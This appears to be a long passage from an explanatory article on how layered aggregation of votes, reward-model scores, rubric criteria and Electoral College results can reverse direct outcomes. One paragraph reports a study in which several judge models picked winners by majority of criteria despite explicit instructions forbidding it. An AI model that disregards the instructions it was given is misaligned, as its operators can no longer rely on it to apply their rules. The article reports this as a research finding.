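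The contradiction comes from a final group of voter 2 (C > A > B), a voter with the reverse ranking (B > A > C) and a third who ranks C > B > A. If the first two form a block, they are indifferent, and the whole group is tied. If the last two form a block instead, their joint preference is the same as voter 3's, B > C > A, by the earlier argument with B and C swapped. The second stage then has voter 2 and two copies of voter 3, who all prefer C to A, so weak Pareto rules out a tie.

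Mori assumes a slightly stronger Pareto condition, but not anonymity or neutrality. This condition, *strong Pareto*, also requires the group to prefer an option if some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent. Mori shows that with three or more options and expected-utility preferences, no rule satisfies both strong Pareto and representative consistency. With two options, the only rules that satisfy both give one option permanent priority. Mori interprets that option as a status quo, which stays in place if even one person strictly prefers it.

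### How an indifferent voter becomes a supporter

The Borda count meets Mori's other three conditions but fails representative consistency, and a group of three is enough to show it. Voter 1 ranks A first, with B and C tied. Voter 2 is indifferent among all three. Voter 3 ranks B first, with A and C tied. With one point for each option ranked lower, A and B each have two points and C has none. (Mori scores ties differently, with the same result.)

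If voters 1 and 2 form a block, their totals are two points for A and none for B or C, so the block reports A first and the other two tied. The second stage counts that ranking once for each member, so voter 2, who had no opinion, now counts as a full supporter of A. This gives A four points to B's two.

*Relative utilitarianism*, which uses strengths of preference, has the same flaw. It rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds them. If someone is indifferent among all the options, each gets 0. In Mori's example, voter 1 assigns 1 to A, 0.5 to C and 0 to B. Voter 2 is indifferent, and voter 3 assigns 1 to B, 0.5 to C and 0 to A. The direct total for each option is 1, so all three tie.

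If voters 1 and 2 form a block, their combined utilities are 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for B, which average to 0.5, 0.25 and 0 per person. The rule stretches every preference to the full range, so it turns the block's averages back into 1, 0.5 and 0 before counting them twice. Adding voter 3's utilities then gives A a total of 2, C 1.5 and B 1. Without the stretching, two copies of the average plus voter 3's utilities would give the original tie.

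### Passing up totals

Mori's theorems apply when a block reports a preference, which the next stage then treats as if every member held it at full strength. They do not apply when a block reports a sum and the next stage simply adds the sums. If u(i) is the score that person i gives an option, and T(J) is the total for a group, then

T(J) = T(K₁) + … + T(Kₘ)

for any division of J into blocks, because the order of addition makes no difference. The developer applies the voting rule only once, to the final totals.

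The nine annotators show the effect of rescaling. Count each preference for A as +1 and each for B as −1.

| Pool | Margin for A | Average per member | Average at full strength | Weighted by three members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators 1–3 | +1 | +1/3 | +1 | +3 |
| Annotators 4–6 | +1 | +1/3 | +1 | +3 |
| Annotators 7–9 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | | | +3 |

The raw margins give the direct result, a win for B. Rescaling triples the first two pools' margins and leaves the third unchanged, which restores the inversion. Averages would also work if they were sent with the pools' headcounts and not rescaled.

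Chambers (2005), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Political Representation*, explains why something like a total is unavoidable. Under any rule that satisfies unanimity, anonymity and representative consistency, when votes are split between two options, either every split gives the same result or every different proportion gives a different result. The second case requires infinitely many outcomes because there are infinitely many proportions. A label that can only be A, B or a tie has too few values for this, but a share such as 44% for A has enough. Proportional representation relies on the same idea, since its outcome is the composition of an assembly.

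Taking the average share of votes is the simplest such rule, but Chambers also considers *quasi-arithmetic means*. These transform each share with a continuous, increasing function g, average the results, and transform back:

g⁻¹( average of g(x) ).

A careful choice of g can come as close as desired to majority rule while keeping representative consistency. One version of Chambers' construction turns a two-to-one pool vote into 97% for A. The nine annotators' pools would then report about 97%, 97% and 0%, and the combined result, about 5% for A, is nearly a clean win for B. Although these reports are close to winner-take-all, the gap between 97% and 100% preserves how narrow the first two results were, so rounding each report to the nearest winner would bring the inversion back. Chambers notes that this approximation doesn't extend to three or more options if each option's share must depend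 only on the support for that option and must never fall when that support rises. Under those requirements, the plain average is the only rule that keeps representative consistency.

### Whether reward scores can be added

Adding totals requires a common unit, which the utilities in Mori's theorem lack. Votes have one by convention, since each annotator counts once however strongly they feel. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten leaves all of that person's choices unchanged, but would let that person outweigh nine others in a sum. Mori points out that Blackorby and Donaldson (1984) used a condition analogous to representative consistency to characterize several utilitarian rules in a setting where utilities are comparable between people.

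Reward-model scores fall somewhere between these cases. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of its predictions. Raw scores from separately trained models therefore have no common zero. A server can easily avoid this problem by comparing the gaps between answers' scores, which share a unit: the log-odds that a label favors one answer over the other. A gap of 2.2 corresponds to nine labels in ten favoring the higher-scoring answer, whichever block the labels came from.

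But that unit differs from a vote count. Suppose three countries with 100 annotators each train their own reward models. In the first, 99 prefer A. In each of the others, 80 prefer B. With unrestricted scores, the fitted gaps (A's score minus B's) are about +4.6, −1.4 and −1.4. Their average is +0.6, so A wins, even though B has 161 of the 300 votes. One model trained on all the labels would put B ahead by about 0.15. The result flips because log-odds grow faster than margins as a vote becomes more lopsided. Moving from 80% to 99% support more than triples the gap, while the margin rises only from 60 to 98 votes.

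Annotators 7 to 9 are unanimous, so the fitted gap for their pool would be infinite. In practice, a developer has to limit it, and the limit can decide the result. The other two pools each have a gap of 0.69 in favor of A, so B wins the sum only if the limit is above about 1.39.

A larger gap also doesn't necessarily mean a stronger preference. Suppose everyone in two blocks prefers A, but annotators in the first choose at random on 20% of comparisons and those in the second on 4%. Their labels favor A 90% and 98% of the time, which gives gaps of 2.2 and 3.9. The second block would have nearly twice the influence because its annotators were more careful. Rescaling both models' scores to the same range, as relative utilitarianism does, could remove this difference, but it would also remove real differences in how divided the blocks are.

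Separately trained reward models therefore don't provide the comparable scores that the escape from Mori's theorem needs. Label counts do, if the aim is to weight each label equally. Blocks can also train one shared model while keeping their labels private. Bradley–Terry training maximizes the log-likelihood, which is a sum with one term per label. If each block calculates how its own terms change with the shared model's parameters, a server can add the results and get exactly the update that pooled labels would give.

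### When every block agrees and the whole does not

Majority rule is at least safe when all the blocks agree. If A has more votes than B in every block, A has more votes overall. With three or more options, some voting rules lack this protection. In a *reinforcement paradox*, the same candidate wins in both parts of an electorate but loses the combined count.

McCune and Wilson (2025), in *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, study how a candidate can win in each of two groups of voters but lose when the groups are combined. In instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates. Officials repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfer those ballots to their next choices until someone has a majority. In a 2022 election for the Alaska Senate, Roselynn Cacy was eliminated first, and Cathy Giessel then beat Roger Holland by 7,883 votes to 5,953.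 McCune and Wilson found a way to split the ballots into two groups so that Holland wins both.

| | First choices: Cacy | Giessel | Holland | Eliminated | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 486 | 624 | 504 | Cacy | Holland 737, Giessel 735 |
| Group 2 | 5,035 | 5,029 | 5,031 | Giessel | Holland 6,887, Cacy 6,337 |
| All ballots | 5,521 | 5,653 | 5,535 | Cacy | Giessel 7,883, Holland 5,953 |

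In the second group, Giessel has the fewest first choices, so Holland never has to face her. Combining the groups changes the order of elimination. Another split of the same ballots makes Cacy, who came last, the winner of both parts.

H. P. Young proved in the 1970s that, given a few other basic conditions, the only rules immune to this paradox are scoring rules, which award fixed points for each position in a ranking and add them up. The Borda count is one of them, and a fitted reward model's scores can reproduce it. If an option has the most Borda points in every block, it has the most overall. The failure in Mori's example arises only because the blocks disagree and pass rankings upward instead of points.

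Rules that fail Young's test can still give the direct result if blocks send enough data. For four answers to a prompt, the Borda count needs four totals from each block, and a rule based on head-to-head majorities needs six margins. Instant-runoff voting can need a separate count for each of the 24 complete rankings, plus any partial ones. McCune and Wilson note that election offices using instant-runoff voting must therefore collect the full rankings in one place, whereas under a scoring rule each precinct can report a few totals.

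The researchers tested 416 real instant-runoff elections from the United States, Scotland and the American Psychological Association, reducing each to its last three candidates. In 103 of them, or 25%, some split of the ballots produced the paradox. Most of these splits were artificial. Where the researchers knew the voters' precincts and kept each precinct whole, they found the paradox in only nine of 304 elections, or 3%. In one of the nine, a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, Nick Resnick won the two northernmost precincts and also won the rest of the district, but lost the election.

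Even the 3% figure counts elections in which a search through the possible groupings found a suitable one. An earlier simulation by Plassmann and Tideman, which McCune and Wilson cite, generated two electorates separately and then combined them. With at least 1,000 voters, the paradox appeared in about 0.02% of cases. A grouping chosen without regard to the votes is therefore unlikely to cause the paradox, but someone who can see the ballots and choose how to divide them could cause it in about a quarter of the elections studied.

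## What happens when several questions are decided at once

A developer that asks annotators several questions about each answer adds a layer of aggregation, even if all the annotators are in one pool. Rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an answer) and written constitutions with separate clauses both add this layer. The developer can either turn each person's judgments into an overall choice and then count people, or decide each criterion by majority and then count criteria.

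Suppose five people compare answers X and Y on three criteria, and each person prefers the answer that does better on most of them.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | X | Y | Y | Y | Y, 3–2 |
| Clarity | X | Y | X | Y | Y | Y, 3–2 |
| Safety | Y | X | X | Y | Y | Y, 3–2 |
| Overall choice | X | X | X | Y | Y | X, 3–2 |

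X wins the overall vote even though Y wins on every criterion, a result known as *Ostrogorski's paradox*. According to Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* (2015), Rae and Daudt named it in 1976 after Moise Ostrogorski, a Russian political sociologist who distrusted political parties. In their version, X and Y are party platforms, and the party with the less popular position on every issue wins the election.

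The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe published a related puzzle in the same year. *Anscombe's paradox* is that a majority of people can be in the minority on a majority of questions. If the group adopts the majority view on each of the three criteria, persons 1, 2 and 3 each lose on two. Persons 4 and 5 win every time, but with a different third ally on each criterion. Miller finds the paradox less surprising once one sees that each criterion has a different majority.

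### Rows first or columns first

This has the same form as the district problem. Miller treats the columns of such a table as five districts with three voters each. X wins three districts by two votes to one and Y wins two by three to zero, so X wins the election with six of the 15 votes. *Two-stage discrete aggregation* (Nermuth, 1992) repeats Deb and Kelsey's observation that if the rows are used as districts instead, Y wins all three districts of five voters. *Compound Majority Paradoxes* (Nurmi, 1999) uses its title for the whole family of cases in which combining majority decisions in one order contradicts the result of combining the same votes in another.

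A direct count of the 15 cells favors Y by nine to six. The count always agrees with the criteria when one answer wins every row, but if the rows are split, either order can contradict it. The count is a less obvious standard for a rubric than for an election, because each cell in a rubric is only part of one person's opinion, while each cell in an election is a voter with an equal claim to be counted.

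The two paradoxes can occur separately. Suppose person 4 comes to prefer X on accuracy. X now wins that criterion, but Y still wins the other two, so counting criteria picks Y and counting people picks X. Anscombe's paradox no longer occurs, because only person 3 loses on most criteria. Mbih and Valeu (2016), in *La vulnérabilité de la règle de la majorité*, give examples of each paradox without the other, and show that with three questions they coincide only when the majority decides all three the same way.

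Grades have the same problem as votes. Nermuth imagines a university that gives each student four marks in each of five subjects, with 1 the best mark. It averages and rounds the marks in each subject, then averages and rounds the subject grades, with halves rounded in the student's favor. A student with thirteen 1s, five 2s and two 3s can get an overall 2, while one with six 1s, ten 2s and four 3s gets a 1. A developer who rounds several raters' scores on each criterion before combining the criteria could make the same mistake.

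Nermuth proves that the problem extends beyond majority rule and rounding. When grades come from a finite ordered list, the only reasonable rules whose results don't depend on the grouping are much like the veto rules that Chambers found. As with the annotators' pools, averages avoid the problem if nobody rounds them between stages and each stage keeps the original weights.

### Combinations that nobody supports

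Suppose three people vote on clauses A, B and C of a constitution. One approves A and B, another A and C, and the third B and C. Each clause passes by two votes to one, although nobody voted for all three. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker call this a paradox of vote aggregation, and later writers call it the *paradox of multiple elections*.

They found that none of about 1.8 million Los Angeles County ballots from 1990, when Californians voted on 28 propositions, matched the winning combination. That is unsurprising with some 268 million possible combinations, but the result for three related environmental bonds is more surprising. The county's voters approved the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6% of them supported. About 26% voted for all three and 25% against all three.

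Sometimes a fixed rule connects the questions. For example, a policy might tell reviewers to refuse a request if and only if it is dangerous and an answer would add something the user couldn't easily find elsewhere.

| | Dangerous? | Would an answer add something? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

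Every reviewer applies the policy correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict it. This is the *discursive dilemma*, which legal scholars studied in courts with several judges. It differs from Ostrogorski's paradox in that each reviewer combines two findings with "and", rather than combining the criteria by majority. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) interprets this as a problem of the same type, where the consistency of the combined judgments is a central concern.

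### Conditions that rule the paradoxes out

The simplest safeguard is a large majority. Carl Wagner's *rule of three-fourths* (1983) states that Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the winning sides average at least 75% support across the questions. To see why, suppose more than half the people disagree with the group's decisions on most questions. Each of them agrees with less than half of the decisions, and everyone else agrees with at most all of them. Average agreement is then below

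½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

With three questions, people who lose on most of them agree with at most one decision, so average agreement of two-thirds is enough to ensure that they are not a majority. Average agreement in the opening table is 60%.

*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) reports that similar opinions also prevent Anscombe's paradox, which cannot occur if every pair of voters differs on less than about 41.4% of the issues.

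Another safeguard is a shared left–right structure in people's preferences. Preferences are *single-switch* if the criteria can be arranged in a line, swapping the labels X and Y on some of them where needed, so that each person's Xs all sit at one end. Laffond and Lainé proved in 2006 that when preferences are single-switch, the combination of the majority's choices never loses a vote to any other combination. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, extend this to criteria with different weights, provided everyone uses the same weights. They also give a fast test for whether preferences are single-switch, and show that any that aren't contain one of two small patterns, up to relabeling. Persons 1 to 4 in the opening table form one of these patterns. Single-switch preferences are rare among random votes, so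 a developer would have to check for them.

Baharav and colleagues also extend Wagner's rule to weighted criteria. A weighted average majority of 75% rules out Anscombe's paradox even if each person weights the criteria differently. If everyone uses the same weights and every criterion has a 75% majority, no other combination can beat the majority's choices.

That last guarantee is weaker than it looks when a developer must choose between two finished answers and can't combine the accuracy of one with the clarity of the other. Suppose four people all prefer X on two of five criteria. Y wins each of the other three criteria by three to one, with a different person preferring X each time. Those three people each prefer X on three of the five criteria, so X wins the overall vote by three to one, even though Y wins most of the criteria with 75% support. Single-switch preferences don't prevent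 this milder form of Ostrogorski's paradox either. Both conditions do rule out cases like the opening table, where one answer wins every criterion but loses the overall vote.

Further problems arise when people weight the criteria differently. Suppose the only criteria are accuracy and clarity. Two people put 90% of their weight on accuracy and prefer Y on it, while three put 55% there and prefer X. Everybody prefers Y on clarity. By total weight, Y wins accuracy by 1.80 to 1.65 and so wins both criteria, but three of the five people prefer X overall. Baharav and colleagues show that when everyone shares the same weights, there is always a combination of decisions that no majority opposes and that matches the majority's choices on questions carrying more than half the total weight. With even two different sets of weights, every combination that no majority opposes can differ almost entirely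 from the majority's choices.

### How often the two orders disagree

Mbih and Valeu calculate the frequencies for three questions, assuming that every way of distributing a large electorate among the eight possible sets of answers is equally likely. The coin-flip column below comes from a normal approximation for a large group whose members answer each question at random.

| | Fair coin flips | All distributions equally likely |
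|---|---|---|
| Ostrogorski's paradox | 22.9% | 17.2% |
| Anscombe's paradox | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Both | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The last row gives the frequency of cases like the opening table, in which one answer wins every criterion but loses the overall vote. In most instances of Ostrogorski's paradox, the answer that loses the overall vote wins only two of the three criteria. Anscombe's paradox becomes rarer as questions are added. In Mbih and Valeu's simulations with 99 voters, its frequency falls to 1.8% with five questions and 0.16% with eleven. Ostrogorski's paradox becomes more common, and they conjecture that its frequency levels off at 27% or 28% as the number of questions, kept odd, increases.

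These models treat the criteria as unrelated, so they probably overstate the risk for chatbot ratings. Someone who likes an answer often rates it well on everything, and if each person preferred a single answer on all their criteria, the two orders would always agree.

### Rubrics and constitutions in AI training

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways of turning a rubric into a reward for training. In explicit aggregation, a language model judges each criterion separately and a formula combines the results. In implicit aggregation, the model reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard explicit formula as

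reward = (sum of wᵢsᵢ) / (sum of the positive weights),

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. An answer can therefore make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones.

If several people score the criteria and the developer only adds up the scores, with the same weights for everyone, it makes no difference whether the developer adds across people or across criteria first. In the opening table, Y gets 9 of 15 points either way. The total can still contradict the overall vote, because person 4's 3–0 preference for Y counts for more than person 1's 2–1 preference for X.

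The order of the two additions matters once the developer takes a majority or applies a cutoff between them. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes binary aggregation, which reduces each criterion's score to pass or fail and then counts the passes. If the developer pools the raters first, a criterion that barely passes counts as much as one that passes unanimously.

A model that gives only an overall verdict may apply a majority rule of its own. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models exact results on five criteria. The instructions banned majority voting and told the models not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted. With reasoning switched off, the models still picked winners in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and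 all of these choices followed the majority of criteria. Models with reasoning switched on broke the instructions twice in 9,720 judgments on a similar test.

Several questions are decided at once both when people choose a constitution's clauses and when a model applies them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the choice of clauses as an election with several winners, in which the candidates are values. If people vote on each clause separately, they can end up with a document that none of them would have written, or one where most of them lose on most clauses. A developer can rule out the second outcome from the vote totals alone if the winning sides average at least 75% of the vote.

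Anthropic at one stage had the model draw a single principle for each judgment when applying its constitution, according to a company description quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025). Over many judgments, this resembles a direct count of the cells, because no step first reduces the principles to a single verdict.

### What studies of real ratings have measured

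Pan and colleagues also studied MultiPref, a dataset in which people compared pairs of chatbot answers both overall and on separate criteria. The researchers used a rule that picks a winner only when one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that rater's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average of the other raters' scores. So people's overall choices closely follow their own judgments on the criteria, but those judgments differ a good deal from person to person. However, Ostrogorski's paradox depends on mixed judgments, such as those of persons 1 to 3, and the rule excludes these.

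Buyl and colleagues compared people's overall choices between pairs of answers with 21 principles from the Collective Constitutional AI project, using GPT-4o to judge which answer better followed each principle. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs. When GPT-4o picked the same answer under every principle that separated the two, human annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in one safety dataset and 14.4% in another. Some of this disagreement may arise because GPT-4o and the annotators read the principles differently, so these rates don't isolate the effect of combining judgments in a different order.

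*From Structure to Validity* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a layer by keeping the criteria and a model's judgments of them fixed while changing how the scores are combined. Grouping the criteria into a hierarchy did not consistently improve accuracy over a flat weighted sum. But two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree about particular answers, and the experiment didn't combine different people's judgments.

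None of these studies measures how often the two orders give different winners. MultiPref could be used to find out, since *ResponseRank* notes that four people judged each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. A researcher could take the majority on each criterion, see which answer wins more criteria, and compare it with the majority's overall choice. The disagreement in the opening table requires more than four raters, at least if each person's overall choice is the answer they prefer on more criteria. With four raters, an answer could still win two of the three criteria and lose the overall vote, because raters can declare ties.

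### Premises or conclusion

Deciding each criterion first is the *premise-based* procedure, and counting overall choices is the *conclusion-based* one. Ostrogorski gave a reason to prefer the first when he objected that elections bundle issues together, so nobody can tell whether any particular measure has majority support. Brams and colleagues gave a mathematical reason by proving that voting on each question separately selects the combination with the most total agreement between voters and decisions. In the opening table, choosing Y on every criterion gives nine matches in total, compared with six for choosing X.

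Separate judgments may also be better evidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) supports judging criteria one at a time by citing research on halo effects, in which a general impression of something influences the ratings of its individual qualities. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that an overall preference can't show which criterion produced it. With K equally weighted criteria, the information an overall comparison gives about any one of them is roughly proportional to 1/K².

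The main objection is that the result depends on how the developer writes the list of criteria. In the version of the table where person 4 prefers X on accuracy, Y wins two criteria to one. If the developer splits accuracy into facts, reasoning and sources, and everybody judges all three as they judged accuracy, X wins three criteria to two, even though nobody has changed their mind about either answer. A list can also omit things that people care about, which they can take into account when they make an overall choice.

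People may also agree on an outcome for different reasons. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) proposes showing difficult cases to people who chose different principles and looking for outcomes that many of them still share. Legal theorists call these incompletely theorized agreements. Persons 1 to 3 have such an agreement on X, and counting by criterion overrides it.

How to resolve the dispute depends on whether the criteria define the decision or only help explain it. A developer who wants to know which of two poems people prefer needs to measure their overall choices, and the criteria are at best a guide to the reasons. A published safety policy is different, because users and regulators expect each decision to follow from stated findings. In the reviewers' example, the drawback of this consistency is that applying the policy to the majority's findings means refusing a request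 that two of the three reviewers would have answered.

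## How often layered elections reverse the popular vote, and why

Elections, unlike most datasets of chatbot ratings, have a long public record of both the layered result and the direct count. The best-studied record comes from the US Electoral College, which has two layers. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, and Washington, DC, has three, for a total of 538. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electors to the candidate with the most votes there, and a candidate needs 270 electors to become president.

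### The American record

Four presidents have won this way with fewer votes than their main rival. The shares below count only votes for the two main candidates.

| Year | Elected | Popular-vote winner | Popular-vote winner's share | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 | Rutherford Hayes | Samuel Tilden | 51.53% | 3.1 |
| 1888 | Benjamin Harrison | Grover Cleveland | 50.41% | 0.8 |
| 2000 | George W. Bush | Al Gore | 50.27% | 0.5 |
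| 2016 | Donald Trump | Hillary Clinton | 51.11% | 2.2 |

Joe Biden won both the popular and the electoral vote in 2020, and Trump won both in 2024. That makes four inversions, all favoring Republicans, in the 50 elections since 1828, the first year in which voters chose the electors in almost every state. Miller (2021), in *The 2016 and 2020 Presidential Elections in Historical and Theoretical Perspective*, finds 13 elections through 2020 with a popular-vote lead of about three points or less, including all four inversions. With Trump's lead of about 1.5 points, 2024 is the 14th.

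Friedman's *Rule of the Fewer* (2024) also counts 1824 as an inversion. Andrew Jackson led in both popular and electoral votes that year but lacked a majority of electors, so the election went to the House of Representatives, which chose John Quincy Adams. Miller leaves that election out because the Electoral College didn't pick the winner. Historians also disagree about whether 1960 was an inversion, because some of Alabama's Democratic electors opposed John F. Kennedy, and one way of counting the votes for them gives Richard Nixon the national popular-vote lead.

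### Simulating close elections

Fifty elections are too few to show whether inversions are likely or whether the country has had bad luck. Geruso, Spears and Talesara (2019), in *Inversions in US Presidential Elections*, address this by simulating many more. They collected state results from 1836 onward and grouped them into periods in which the same two parties competed over a fairly stable map. The main periods are 1836–1852, 1872–1888 and 1988–2016. For each one, they fitted models of the form

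vote share in a state = its usual share + national swing + swing common to similar states + the state's own swing.

Each set of random swings produces one plausible election. The vote totals determine the popular winner, and the elector totals determine the president. The researchers repeated this 100,000 times for each model.

In the baseline model, which leaves out the swing common to similar states, the popular-vote winner loses 42% of modern-period elections with a popular-vote margin of one percentage point or less. The figure is 44% for the period after the Civil War and 39% for the earliest period. One percentage point was about 1.3 million votes in 2016. The risk falls only gradually as the margin widens. In the modern period, it is 35% for all races within two points, and a Democrat who wins the popular vote by three points still has a 15% chance of losing the election.

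The modern period has only eight elections, too few to establish how 50 states and Washington, DC, move together, so Geruso and colleagues tried 109 versions of the modern model. Some let every state swing independently, while others linked states by region, racial composition or education. Another group used no fitted curve and drew each state's result from its own past results. Some versions left out the years with inversions. Across all 109, the lowest estimated chance of an inversion in a race within one point was 40%, and the median was 43%. The historical record is thin but consistent with this. Six elections from 1836 to 2016 had margins within one point, so a 40% risk implies 2.4 inversions, and there were two.

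Arithmetic explains part of this stability. Near an exact tie, moving a handful of votes changes who wins the popular vote but almost never changes who becomes president. In the baseline model, modern Republicans have about a 65% chance of winning the presidency in a tied race. The risk of an inversion is therefore about 65% if the Democrat is barely ahead and 35% if the Republican is, which averages 50%. Any winner-take-all system with many blocks has the same average near a tie, whichever side it favors. The more informative finding from the simulations is that a one-point lead lowers the risk only a little.

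The party that benefits is much less stable. Across 12 modern models, Republicans win between 62% and 93% of the simulated inversions. In simulations of 1872 to 1888, Democrats win about 60% of the elections in which they narrowly lose the popular vote. Republicans won both actual inversions in those years, so the historical cases alone would wrongly suggest that Republicans had the advantage.

### The inversion interval

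Miller's earlier study of the Electoral College uses a simpler method called *uniform swing*. It shifts the vote in every state of a real election by the same number of percentage points and records the shift at which a different candidate wins the presidency.

In 1988 Michael Dukakis won 46.10% of the two-party vote and carried states with 112 electors. His narrowest defeat was in Illinois, where he had 48.95%. An extra 1.05 points in every state would have won him Illinois and raised his total to 136 electors. A uniform shift that gave him exactly half the national vote would have raised it to 252, still short of the 270 he needed. He would have reached 270 only at 50.08%. Between 50% and 50.08%, he would have won the popular vote and lost the election. This 0.08-point range is the *inversion interval* for 1988.

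That was the narrowest interval in any election Miller studied through 2008. The 2016 interval was 1.53 points wide, and Clinton's 51.11% fell inside it. The 1940 interval was almost as wide, at 1.51 points, but it had no effect because the race wasn't close enough.

The average width through 2008 was 0.76 points, leaving out most elections in which a third candidate won electors. To turn this into a probability, Miller treats the Democratic share of the vote as normally distributed around 50%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Near its center, a normal curve has a height of about 0.399 divided by the standard deviation, so the chance of landing inside an average interval is roughly

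0.76 × 0.399 / 6.2 ≈ 0.05.

A system with a narrow interval can still be at risk if its elections are close. From 1988 to 2008 the average width was only 0.43 points, but the elections were also closer, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The same calculation gives a 4.6% risk of a reversal, almost equal to the risk for the whole record.

### How 5% and 40% fit together

Miller's 5% is the inversion rate for all elections, while Geruso and colleagues' 40% covers only those within one point. About one presidential election in eight has been that close, so a 40% rate among them would produce inversions in about 5% of all elections. Inversions at wider margins, such as those of 1876 and 2016, add a little more. When Geruso and colleagues extended their modern model back to 1964, 5.9% of all simulated elections were inversions. Both overall figures are far below the 20.6% for coin-flipping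 voters in many equal blocks, mainly because coin flips almost always produce a near tie, unlike many real elections.

The two studies also use different units. Miller's intervals measure a candidate's share of the vote, and a 50.5% share is a one-point lead. From the historical intervals, Miller estimates that a popular-vote winner has about a 50% risk of losing the election with barely more than half the vote, 25% with a 50.5% share and 12.5% with 51%. The average risk for leads between zero and one point is roughly 37%, close to the simulated figure.

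Uniform swing assumes that all states move together, so they always tip in the same order, and an inversion in any one election can favor only one party. If states can also move separately, either party could win by inversion in the same year. Simulations that allow this are therefore better for estimating the risk in a future race, while the interval is easier to check because it requires only one election's results.

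### Where the discrepancy comes from

Both studies look for causes by changing the rules for allocating electors and recounting the same votes.

Every state receives two electors for its senators, whatever its population, so Wyoming has more than three times as many electors per person as California. This extra weight for small states gets much of the public attention, but removing the two electors mostly changes which party benefits. In the modern simulations, it reduces the risk of an inversion in a one-point race only from 42.4% to 41.6%. In Miller's recount of past elections without these electors, Tilden would have won in 1876 and Gore in 2000, but Cleveland would still have lost in 1888, and Woodrow Wilson would have lost in 1916 despite winning the popular vote.

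Under winner-take-all counting, votes beyond those needed to carry a state earn no more electors, so the result depends partly on where each party's supporters live. Clinton won California by 30 points in 2016, New York by 22 and Illinois by 17, but the size of those margins helped her only in the popular vote.

In 1860, Abraham Lincoln won the presidency with just under 40% of the vote against three rivals. Miller calculates that if a single opponent had received all of the rivals' votes, 60% of the total, Lincoln would still have won by 169 electors to 134. This is because he carried most northern states by modest margins, while his opponents took almost every vote in the slave states. The combined opponent would have needed about 62% of the national vote to win.

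Turnout also creates a gap between the electoral and popular results. A state's number of electors depends on the census count of all residents, including children and noncitizens, but the popular total includes only those who vote. Votes cast in 2016 amounted to 29% of the population in Texas and 55% in New Hampshire. A state keeps the same number of electors when turnout is low, so each vote in Texas counts for more than it would if more Texans voted. The census figures also go out of date. The 2020 election used counts from 2010, although the population of Texas had grown by about 15% since then.

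This gap was much more damaging after the Civil War. Southern states received electors for their Black residents but prevented many of those residents from voting. A small, mostly white electorate therefore controlled more electors than its votes justified, which helped the Democrats. In 1888, votes cast equaled only 7% of the population in South Carolina, where most residents were Black, and 26% in Colorado. Geruso and colleagues trace most of the Democrats' advantage in that period to turnout rather than to small states or wasted votes.

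Rounding adds two smaller errors. Electors come in whole numbers, so a state can't receive exactly the share its population would justify. States also change sides all at once, so even if neither party has a lasting advantage, the state that decides the election will rarely tip at exactly 50% of the national vote. Miller attributes the 0.08-point interval in 1988 to this second kind of rounding.

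These causes can cancel one another. For much of the first half of the twentieth century, low turnout in the South gave Democrats more electors per vote, but they also wasted votes there by winning with huge majorities. Miller tests what would have happened if each state's share of electors had exactly matched its share of the votes cast. This removes the turnout advantage but not the wasted votes, so the inversion intervals widen on average.

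### What reforms would leave in place

Geruso and colleagues simulated removing the electors that states receive for their senators, dividing each state's electors in proportion to its vote, and making both changes together. In the earliest period, the risk that a one-point race would reverse the popular vote started at 39%, and none of these options reduced it below 35%. In the period after the Civil War, dividing electors proportionally tilted the system further toward the Democrats, because it ended the waste of votes in safe states but kept the advantage from voter suppression.

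The researchers then combined both changes with a larger House of Representatives, testing sizes up to 10,000 seats, which makes rounding errors very small. But in the modern period, the risk of a reversal in a race within one point still did not fall below about 10%. The remaining discrepancy comes from the difference between the people the census counted and the people who voted. An up-to-date census would not remove it, because turnout would still vary from state to state.

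Those recounts assume that everybody would have voted the same way under the new rules. But candidates now concentrate on a few closely divided states, and they would campaign elsewhere under different rules. Geruso and colleagues also ran a rough simulation of this change in campaigning, which generally produced somewhat more inversions than the plain recount. They conclude that only a national popular vote would eliminate the risk.

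Smaller blocks can widen the inversion interval. Maine and Nebraska give one elector to the winner of each congressional district and two to the statewide winner. If every state had done this in 2016, Clinton would have won 248 electors instead of 233, but the inversion interval would have doubled to about three points. Miller suggests that Republican gerrymandering, the drawing of district boundaries for partisan advantage, is the likely reason. Dividing electors proportionally, with fractions allowed, would have narrowed the interval to about half a point and given Clinton the presidency with 272.4 electors.

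### Inversions in parliamentary elections

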